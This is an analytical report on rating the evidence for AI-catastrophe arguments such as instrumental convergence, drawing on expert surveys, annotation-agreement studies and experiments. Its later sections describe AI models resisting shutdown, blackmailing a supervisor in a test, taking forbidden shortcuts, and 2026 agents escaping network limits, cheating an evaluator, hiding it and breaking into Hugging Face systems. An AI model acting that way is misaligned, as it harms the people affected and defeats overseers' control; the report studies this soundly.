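The study is small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about the field as a whole. The study is better evidence that discussion changes people's views little. A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, but it means that eleven similar opinions should count for less than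 eleven independent ones.

### Experts who have not heard the argument

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey sent to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, many of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About a tenth responded, and the analysis used 111 responses.

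Of these respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, as had 70% of academics. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. The survey's abstract wrongly gives this 21% as the share who had heard of it. For comparison, 33% knew little or nothing about the AI alignment problem, and 2% knew little or nothing about logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of them probably accepted something close to the conclusion without knowing the argument, perhaps from films or from a general feeling about intelligent things. Some respondents may also have known the idea but not its name, so 63% is an upper estimate of how many had never thought about it.

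Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. People who knew the term were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

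Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news story that did not mention the larger dangers. None of the passages changed opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics who spent 80 hours with the arguments hardly changed their views either. Unfamiliarity probably explains why many researchers have no considered view, but it does not explain why people who have studied the argument disagree.

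### How well do people agree on quality?

Researchers who work on computer analysis of language have measured agreement about argument quality directly, usually on short arguments about public issues. Raw percentages can mislead because people sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers use statistics such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

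Suppose two readers each call half of a set of arguments strong. They would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but allows more than two raters.

In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate arguments as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions, including cogency, which means that an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, advised researchers to rely on ratings only when alpha is above about 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it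 is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

Even these modest figures may overstate agreement, because the organisers picked the three experts from a pool of seven for agreeing with each other in a trial run, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024). Crowd workers agreed much less when Gretz and colleagues (2020) asked them whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument in a speech. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that their average kappa was 0.12, which in the example of the two readers would mean agreeing on 56% of the arguments.

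The number of points on the scale probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), annotators agreed at least as well on a five-point scale as on a three-point one. Clear definitions seem to matter more. In *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two researchers adapted Wachsmuth's definitions to discussions about software usability. Another researcher then applied them to 61 discussions, and the average kappa was 0.77. These raters were colleagues working on a narrow subject, which no doubt helped.

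The 951 examples in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) are a better model for Carlsmith's report than short debating points are, because they include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Each example pairs a text with a critique of it, and raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, correctness and how central its target is to the text. The idea is that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree on whether an objection to it is any good.

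One of their texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Aunt Dahlia is right about everything she believes.
3. So Bertie really ought to marry her.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise would be true only if Bertie really ought to do what Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

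In a more systematic test of agreement, four raters scored 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two others scored some of them. The group then met for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, where 0 means identical. Before the discussion, the raters' distances from the group's eventual average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069.

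Discussion resolved nearly all the large disagreements, bringing all raters within 0.3 of each other. Most of these disagreements had come from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Three remained, including one about how intuitively compelling an example was. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

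This is the best evidence here that people can grade a conceptual argument consistently, and it contrasts sharply with the results from the forecasters who talked for eight weeks. But the raters were a handful of collaborators with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that others might have disagreed more. They also found scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to settle than extreme ones. Serious arguments about AI catastrophe presumably fall mostly in that middle range, where neither side has made an obvious mistake.

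### Language models as judges

An assessor could also ask language models for ratings, which are cheap and repeatable. Cooper and colleagues found that GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.169 away from the experts' final average, further than any expert had been before the discussion. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia a score of 0.9. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models have probably narrowed the gap. Extra reasoning time made little difference in that study.

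In later work, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on material where people didn't agree much. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 openly available models with human judgements of which of two arguments was better. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 with the human judgements.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a model with Wachsmuth's three experts using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same items. The model's tau with the experts was 0.45 to 0.47, within the range of 0.428 to 0.545 that the experts reached with one another. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means that two judges put about 72% of pairs in the same order. A model that matches this standard is as good as another expert, so its judgment should carry the same weight as one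 more expert's.

Models agree with each other more often. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether defences of moral choices failed a set of criteria for good arguments, and gave the same verdict in 89.6% of 3,389 cases. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If, hypothetically, each model had passed 90% of the defences, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.42.

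### What the IPCC's rating would capture

People can agree that an argument is valid, that its premises are true, or that its conclusion is probable. None of the reviewers' main objections was that Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't follow from his six premises. Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, also accepts the proofs behind the power-seeking theorems. People sometimes dispute validity, as Müller and Cannon do in their objection about the two senses of "intelligence", but they disagree much more about premises.

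Readers can agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about the premises, and a poll about catastrophe alone would miss that disagreement. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the probability of catastrophe at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be possible by 2070 and a 95% chance of harmful power-seeking if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10%, respectively.

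The IPCC's agreement rating applies to a finding as its authors word it. If they write that AI is likely to disempower humanity, the rating will measure agreement with that conclusion. It will not distinguish critics who find the reasoning poor from critics who admire it but doubt one premise, or from researchers who have never examined it. The authors could record these differences only in the traceable account.

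They could instead write several findings, one for the inference and one for each premise, and rate agreement on each. This would fit the guidance on conditional findings, and it would show that Garfinkel and Soares agree on some points and disagree sharply on others. The authors would still have to decide whose agreement counts. Asking people to summarise an argument before giving an opinion on it, as the forecasters did in their video calls, would screen out those who have not assessed it, but it might leave a panel made up largely of people who studied the argument because it already worried them.

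## What happens to an argument's standing when part of it is tested?

For years, people assessing the AI arguments had little to rate except the reasoning and people's opinions of it. Researchers have now tested language models for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, and in 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into another company's computers.

A test can change how much confidence an argument's premises deserve, but not whether the argument is valid. The test usually bears on the premises indirectly. For example, seeing Anna in a café before it opens makes it more likely that she has a key, and how much more likely depends on how often the owner lets people in early.

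### How far should one observation move a reader?

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader gives 30% credence to Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, read as the claim that AI systems trained by current methods tend to pursue things like survival and resources. A researcher then tests whether a model resists being shut down. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing resistance if the thesis holds, and a 40% chance if it doesn't, because a model might resist for some other reason. The model resists:

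thesis holds and the model resists: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

thesis fails and the model resists: 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

new credence: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) = 0.46

The reader's credence rises from 30% to about 46%. If the model had not resisted, the credence would have fallen to 12.5%. The result therefore matters, but a reader who started out doubtful is still slightly doubtful.

Most arguments about such tests are about the 40%, the chance of seeing the behaviour even if the thesis is false:

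| Chance of resistance if the thesis holds | Chance if it doesn't | Credence after seeing resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |

A second test that also found resistance would raise the 46% to 63%, but only if the two results were independent. If both tests had used the same confusing instructions, the second result would add almost nothing.

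### InstrumentalEval and the OLMo-3 checkpoints

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks test a model for six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour being tested. The tested model's instrumental rate is the share of its answers that score at least 0.5.

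*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) studied the effect of reinforcement learning by following a single model through its training, because finished models also differ in size, data and much else. The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, whose developer has released checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages. It first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, a program checks each answer, for example by running the code the model has written, and rewards the correct ones.

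| Stage | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The biggest jump between neighbouring checkpoints came from the preference training, before this kind of reinforcement learning had started. The peak at step 200 may be partly luck, since one task changes the rate by 1.3 points and the neighbouring checkpoints were at 34% and 38%. The later decline is clearer. Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks stopped producing a flagged answer and 3 started to. If each of the 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

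The result also relies heavily on one judge. GPT-4o gave the scores in the table, and Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers as a check. The two judges agreed on 88.2% of the final model's answers, the highest figure of any checkpoint. But GPT-4o had flagged 11.8% of those answers, so agreement would also be 88.2% if Gemini had flagged none. The same is true of the first checkpoint (25% flagged, 75% agreement) and at least seven others. Gemini apparently flagged almost nothing at any stage, so its scores don't independently support the rise and fall. A reader who trusted Gemini over GPT-4o would conclude that there was hardly any instrumental behaviour.

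Taken at face value, GPT-4o's scores count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always strengthens instrumental behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter version also dropped, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct maths or code gives a model little incentive to seek resources or deceive anyone, but they warn against treating the result as a sign that such training is safe. Other training might have the opposite effect. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

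Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will seek power if it has goals that power would serve, not that every kind of reinforcement learning will make a model seek power. The OLMo-3 results are therefore evidence about what one kind of training puts into a model, which is the linking assumption. They provide little evidence for or against the reasoning about what a goal-directed agent would do.

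### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Survival is the most famous item on Bostrom's list, and the evidence about it has attracted the most scrutiny. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad sets out what he calls the Empirical Argument:

1. Some leading AI systems already resist shutdown in some situations.
2. So, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
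3. So some of them will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

He expects critics to accept the first two claims and dispute the third.

His main example is a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. After the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others brought its rate down to 2%.

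Thorstad gives four reasons why this is weak evidence for the third claim. No model was doing anything harmful, let alone catastrophic. It was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4. Further clarification removed the rest, as researchers at Google DeepMind found when they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

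The DeepMind result about replacement is the most informative, because an agent that valued its own survival should resist harder on learning that it was about to be erased, and the models did the opposite. They behaved more as if they had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they complied once told which took priority.

Thorstad's first reason is less persuasive. Nobody could responsibly put a model in a position to cause an existential catastrophe to see whether it would let people switch it off. Because this complaint applies to every possible experiment, we can't use it to judge the quality of this one. It does show that the step from the second claim to the third will always need some reasoning as well as data.

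### Why did the model do it?

The shutdown study illustrates one of several rival explanations for behaviour that looks instrumental:

| Explanation | How it would produce the behaviour | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The model gives the assigned task priority over a request that it should have obeyed | State clearly which instruction comes first |
| Prompt design | The wording hints at the answer that the tester is looking for | Remove the hints and see whether the behaviour persists |
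| Role-play | The model treats the scenario as fiction and plays the part of a rogue AI | Use ordinary settings, and vary how dramatic they are |
| Imitation of training text | The model has read many accounts of people or machines behaving this way | Vary whether the behaviour is useful, and look inside the model |

Prompt design is a problem for InstrumentalEval. One task puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks it to describe "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes secret steps may only be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues marked 41 of the 76 prompts as having harmful framing, and found that the framing accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. The prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so their wording cannot by itself explain why the rate fell, but it may have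 made every rate higher than it would be in ordinary use.

Role-play probably matters more in an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. This plot is common in thrillers, and the model's training data presumably included many of them.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test with these rivals in mind, in which AI agents did seven dull office tasks on a computer. In one, a team's budget was about to run out. The agent could cut costs and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers recorded what the agent did and ignored how it explained itself. They ran ten models through eight variants of every task,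 three times each, for 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the rules permitted it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the 86.

The differences between variants are more informative than the total:

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
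| The same, with a threat to somebody's existence added | 1.4% |
| Policy on the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The more dramatic versions did not produce more misbehaviour, though they should have if the models had been acting out a drama. The shortcut's usefulness made a large difference. Agents with permission to take the shortcut almost never took it when it didn't help, and agents took a forbidden shortcut most often when they had no other way to finish. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed from the records, the agent had tried the official route first.

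Imitation is harder to rule out, because many employees try the proper procedure, find that it doesn't work and then cut a corner. A model that had learned to behave like them would produce the same pattern. The finding also concerns a single goal that the researchers assigned, whereas the thesis is about means that serve almost any goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Even in the variant with the blocked route, agents in more than 80% of runs left the task unfinished rather than break the rules. Other things the models had learned usually outweighed the usefulness of the shortcut, which is Thorstad's point about agents with several goals.

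A machine that resists shutdown because it is copying a film villain is just as hard to switch off as one that resists for another reason, but the reason affects how common we should expect the behaviour to be in future. If the machine misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should fix the problem. If it was imitating its training data, better data might fix it. If it was competently pursuing a goal, the behaviour should become more common as systems get better at planning.

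### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most dramatic evidence came from incidents during training and testing at OpenAI, not from an experiment on instrumental convergence. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outlines what happened. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and appointed its 40 members. Between May and July 2026, agents working on cybersecurity tasks got around the restrictions on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an automated evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

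METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one week of the incident with the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The roughly 1,200 agents involved worked out a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the results. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra explains that most of the agents already had a way to get the answers and were looking for information about the scorer.

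The agents sought computer access, information, allies and secrecy, all of which would help with many goals besides a high score. They sought these on a large scale, from real systems, and no researcher had written a scenario to tempt them. It is hard to maintain that agents of this kind would never notice such means or never use them.

The incident fits the theory less well in other ways. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results so that others could learn from them, and several of these ended their runs early. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would not have done this. A defender of the theory could reply that the agents shared a goal and the sacrifice served it, and perhaps that is true. But a theory that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice gains little support from observing either. The agents were also practising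 how to break into software, so when they broke in, they may partly have been using a skill they had learned. And because the 1,200 agents had similar training and the same task, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel treats neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation of the incident and its immediate lesson. It considers a second possibility more serious, that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

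Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel blames the model for the failures of the company that built and ran it. In their view, the system did what its makers had set it up to do, because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, which made harmful shortcuts "the logical route". They think corporate liability law already gives governments enough reason to act. They also warn against reading the agents' messages as the thoughts of a human-like mind, because a language model writes whatever is plausible given its training data and context.

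Tucker and colleagues seem right about responsibility. A company that lets its test agents reach another firm's computers has failed at something, whatever was going on inside the agents. But this doesn't settle what the mechanism was, because a badly secured test and a misaligned agent can both be causes of the same break-in. Their objection also comes close to restating instrumental convergence. They say that a fixed goal and weak restraints make harmful shortcuts the logical route, which implies that an agent can have a reason to do harm without anyone giving it a harmful goal. They mainly dispute whether this is a mystery about machines or a foreseeable result of how companies train and test them.

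Their warning about the messages deserves more weight. Agents that write about "sacrifice" may be borrowing the language of human teamwork, so inferring motives from such words could mislead investigators. The agents' actions are better evidence, because the attack on Hugging Face happened whatever their notes meant.

### Which versions of the theses the results bear on

| Evidence | Version it bears on | Effect |
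|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 checkpoints | Goal Pursuit, for models rewarded for checkable answers | Weakly against |
| Shutdown during maths problems | Goal Pursuit, for survival | Little, once instructions are clear |
| Office tasks with a shortcut | Goal Pursuit, for one assigned goal | Modestly in favour, though restraint usually won |
| The 2026 incident | Goal Pursuit, and orthogonality in its strongest version, about the goals training produces | In favour, for one kind of agent |

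This evidence doesn't affect the weak version of orthogonality, which is only about what is possible. Goal Realization was hardly in doubt. The researchers who built the office tasks could decide in advance which shortcuts would be useful, and they needed the experiment only to learn whether agents would take them.

The incident bears on the strongest version of orthogonality because OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to prioritize the score over the rules. The boat-race problem has now appeared in far more capable systems that could hide what they were doing, so it is harder to dismiss such cases as quirks of simple programs.

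There is still no direct test of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted to disempower people, and the agents sought only as much power as would help them pass a test. Cotra nevertheless felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Cotra expects that, within about six months of writing, agents will be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. This is an informed personal judgement about where a trend is heading, and it still rests mostly on reasoning.

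### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Conceptual arguments about catastrophe concern systems more capable than those in any of these studies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviour such as self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged that none of the studies gave strong grounds for generalising to real use. Most of the evidence came from artificial settings, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. They added that negative results would not refute the theory, because the behaviour it predicts might appear only at untested levels of capability.

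This caution is correct, but it applies to both reassuring and alarming results. A weak system may be harmless only because it can't think of a good plan or carry one out. Another may misbehave only because it is confused, while a stronger one might understand what people meant. There is some evidence for both possibilities. The most capable of Schlatter's models resisted shutdown most, and the larger OLMo-3 model had a higher instrumental rate than the smaller one at both stages the researchers compared. Yet clear instructions stopped nearly all of the shutdown resistance, and two of the advanced models in the office tasks never took the forbidden shortcut.

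The earlier calculation can include this doubt. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the test reveals anything about more capable systems, and that otherwise the result is a coin toss. The chance of seeing resistance is then 65% if the thesis holds for those systems and 45% if it doesn't. Seeing resistance would raise the reader's credence from 30% to 38% instead of 46%, and a reassuring result would lower it to about 21% instead of 12.5%.

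Stronger systems may also recognise when they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could detect it only when a model put it into words. If a system knows people are watching, we would expect it to behave well whether it is trustworthy or waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. As systems get better at telling tests from ordinary work, each reassuring result will therefore lower a careful reader's credence in the argument by less, unless researchers find a way to see how the system reaches its decisions.

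## What rating would the two arguments get?

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments, and neither grades its findings the way the IPCC does. A minister who reads their reports can learn that experts worry about losing control of AI, but not how much of that worry is based on experiments and how much on reasoning about agents nobody has built.

### How AI assessments present the arguments

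Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call the evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, robust. For risks that may come from future systems, they write that the evidence relies on modelling, laboratory studies and "theoretical analysis". They use "robust" in its everyday sense, not as a rating on a scale, and don't explain how strong the theoretical analysis is as evidence.

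In other ways their section on loss of control is careful. Loss of control would require systems that are able to escape human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues call it "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They explain that some experts find such scenarios implausible, that others think them likely enough to deserve attention, and that the two groups disagree about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. This is more useful to a reader than "low agreement", which is all an IPCC team might write.

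The theory of instrumental convergence, however, has nearly disappeared from these reports. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described mathematical findings that many AI agents could tend to accumulate resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation. It warned that these findings were not straightforward to apply to the real world, and that support for such behaviour under more realistic conditions was weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control because the evidence on the factors behind it was mixed. The 2026 section relies mostly on laboratory experiments, and mentions instrumental convergence mainly in a remark that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal.

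It makes sense to prefer experiments now that there are some, but Bengio and colleagues also conclude that there is too little evidence to determine how the behaviour of today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. Anyone forecasting how those systems will behave has to fill that gap with theory, so readers need to know which theory was used and what it assumes.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July, two months before its brief on the OpenAI incident. The panel promises a balanced analysis, which it defines as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Taken literally, this would leave arguments without data unassessed, but the panel does use theory, most openly when it discusses the economy. It presents forecasts ranging from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years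 to a model of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply, and explains which assumptions lead to the different results.

The panel does not treat loss of control this way. It writes that the risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act, and that it is harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart people. The second claim is a theoretical argument, which the panel states in a single clause without rating it or mentioning anyone who disputes it. In section 3.4, on security, the panel lists loss of control among the prominent alignment risks, alongside bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People have documented bias and sycophancy in products that millions use, but nobody has seen a permanent loss of control. An evidence rating would have made this difference clear.

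Section 4.1 lists areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include productivity, jobs, biological weapons, the environment and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control. The list is only a set of examples, so the omission may mean little, but a reader could easily infer that scientists understand loss of control better than productivity. The only statement about agreement is that the members broadly agree with the findings as a whole, which include those on both crop forecasts and loss of control.

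Uuk and colleagues come closer to separating reasoning from data. They review threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how people could lose control of AI, separately from the experimental studies. One threat model is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI will probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. But several of the threat models share the premise that training will produce misaligned goals, so an IPCC team could not count them as independent lines of evidence.

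The UN panel differs from the IPCC and might have reasons not to want its scale. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) think that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide. They also point out that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. They use the historian Thomas Kuhn's account, in which a young field has many competing theories and no shared ground rules. In such a field, "low agreement" might mean that researchers have weighed the same evidence differently, or that they don't accept the same kinds of evidence. The second seems more accurate for AI catastrophe, since the sceptical and concerned forecasters who argued for eight weeks differed over how far to trust theoretical arguments.

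On the question of whose agreement should count, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for the machine-learning conference. The conference's researchers are an obvious choice for questions about training, but most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it.

### Six claims on the grid

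The illustrative ratings below apply the 2010 guidance to the evidence described so far, and another team could defend different ones. The agreement ratings are less reliable than the evidence ratings because nobody has polled experts on these six claims, so they rely on published criticism, the reviews of Carlsmith's report and surveys on related questions.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Is a confidence level allowed? | Main reason |
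|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orthogonality, weak:** great skill at planning is compatible with almost any final goal | Robust | Medium | Yes, probably high | Software shows that planning and goals can be separate, but some philosophers reject the claim for general intelligence |
| **Orthogonality, stronger:** a mind with a strange or harmful goal is no harder to build than a benevolent one | Limited | Low | No | Plausible if programmers write the goal in code, doubtful if the system learns from human writing |
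| **Orthogonality, strongest:** the systems people train are likely to end up with goals nobody intended | Medium | Medium | Probably not | Training has often produced unintended behaviour, but nobody can measure a system's goals |
| **Goal Realization:** power would help with most goals | Robust | High | Yes, very high | Close to a definition, at least for a single open-ended goal |
| **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power | Limited | Low | No | Experiments point in different directions, and the theorems assume a spread of goals that nobody has checked |
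| **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would seek it to a degree that disempowers humanity | Limited | Low | No | No direct test exists |

The evidence for the weak version of orthogonality can be called robust even though nobody has built a superintelligent machine, because the claim is only about what is possible. Two independent kinds of evidence support it: the chess program that plays to lose, and brilliant human planners, who have served almost every cause. Neither includes a mind far more capable than a person's, so a cautious team might write "medium". The rating also depends on the wording. If the finding were about every generally intelligent mind, Müller and Cannon's objection would apply with full force, and medium evidence with medium agreement would be fairer, though the guidance has no rule for that combination.

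The strongest version is the hardest to rate. The boat race, CoinRun and the 2026 incident all fit it, and even Thorstad would not be surprised by slight misalignment, so agreement rates medium here. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed much more about his Alignment Difficulty premise, but that premise is more demanding. Paragraph 11A of the guidance would then probably rule out a confidence level.

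A team could avoid the problem by rating a claim about behaviour instead: "Training often produces behaviour that developers did not intend." This finding would have robust evidence and high agreement. But the argument for catastrophe depends on the system having a lasting goal that it would pursue in new situations, and unintended behaviour might come from a misunderstanding or a bad habit instead.

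Goal Pursuit has evidence of several types, including proofs, experiments and a real incident, but that evidence is inconsistent. The shutdown and OLMo-3 tests gave it little or no support, whereas the 2026 incident counted in its favour. Somebody who gave more weight to the incident could rate the evidence "medium". With low agreement, this would move the claim from a cell where the guidance forbids a confidence level to one where it has no rule. A one-step change in the evidence rating can therefore decide whether policymakers see "low confidence" or no confidence level.

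The phrase "a wide range of intelligent agents" lowers the rating more than anything else. After 2026, a team could write the narrower finding that some AI agents have sought unauthorised access and resources because these helped with a task. This finding needs no qualifier, because investigators have documented the behaviour. It is weaker than Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, but it refutes the view that such behaviour exists only in theory.

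Some of the ratings look different next to the ratings of the opposite claims. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider reciprocal statements, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. The reciprocal of the last row is that advanced agents will not seek power to a catastrophic degree. This claim also has limited evidence and low agreement, since it is a forecast about untested systems. A chapter that rated only the alarming claim would make the reassuring one look like the default.

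### What should an assessor rate?

The table treats reasoning as evidence, grades claims that are nearly definitions, and rates claims without their conditions. There are arguments against each choice.

**Untested arguments are limited evidence.** On this view, an assessor should rate both theses "limited" however good the reasoning is, because even an excellent argument is only one line of evidence. The rule would also keep assessors from being swayed by eloquence. The doctors who prescribed heart drugs after hearing a persuasive story about extra heartbeats would have done better to follow it.

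The rule is safe, but it gives Carlsmith's six premises the same rating as the plot of a film. It would also give a "limited" rating to the claim that power helps an agent achieve open-ended goals, which almost nobody doubts. The rule ignores how good the reasoning is, which is one of the things authors should consider under the guidance.

Theory should get a higher rating. The guidance counts theory as evidence, and an understanding of the processes was enough for the IPCC to have high confidence that the Atlantic currents will weaken. Computers can now check proofs line by line, so a theorem about power-seeking may be more certain than most measurements.

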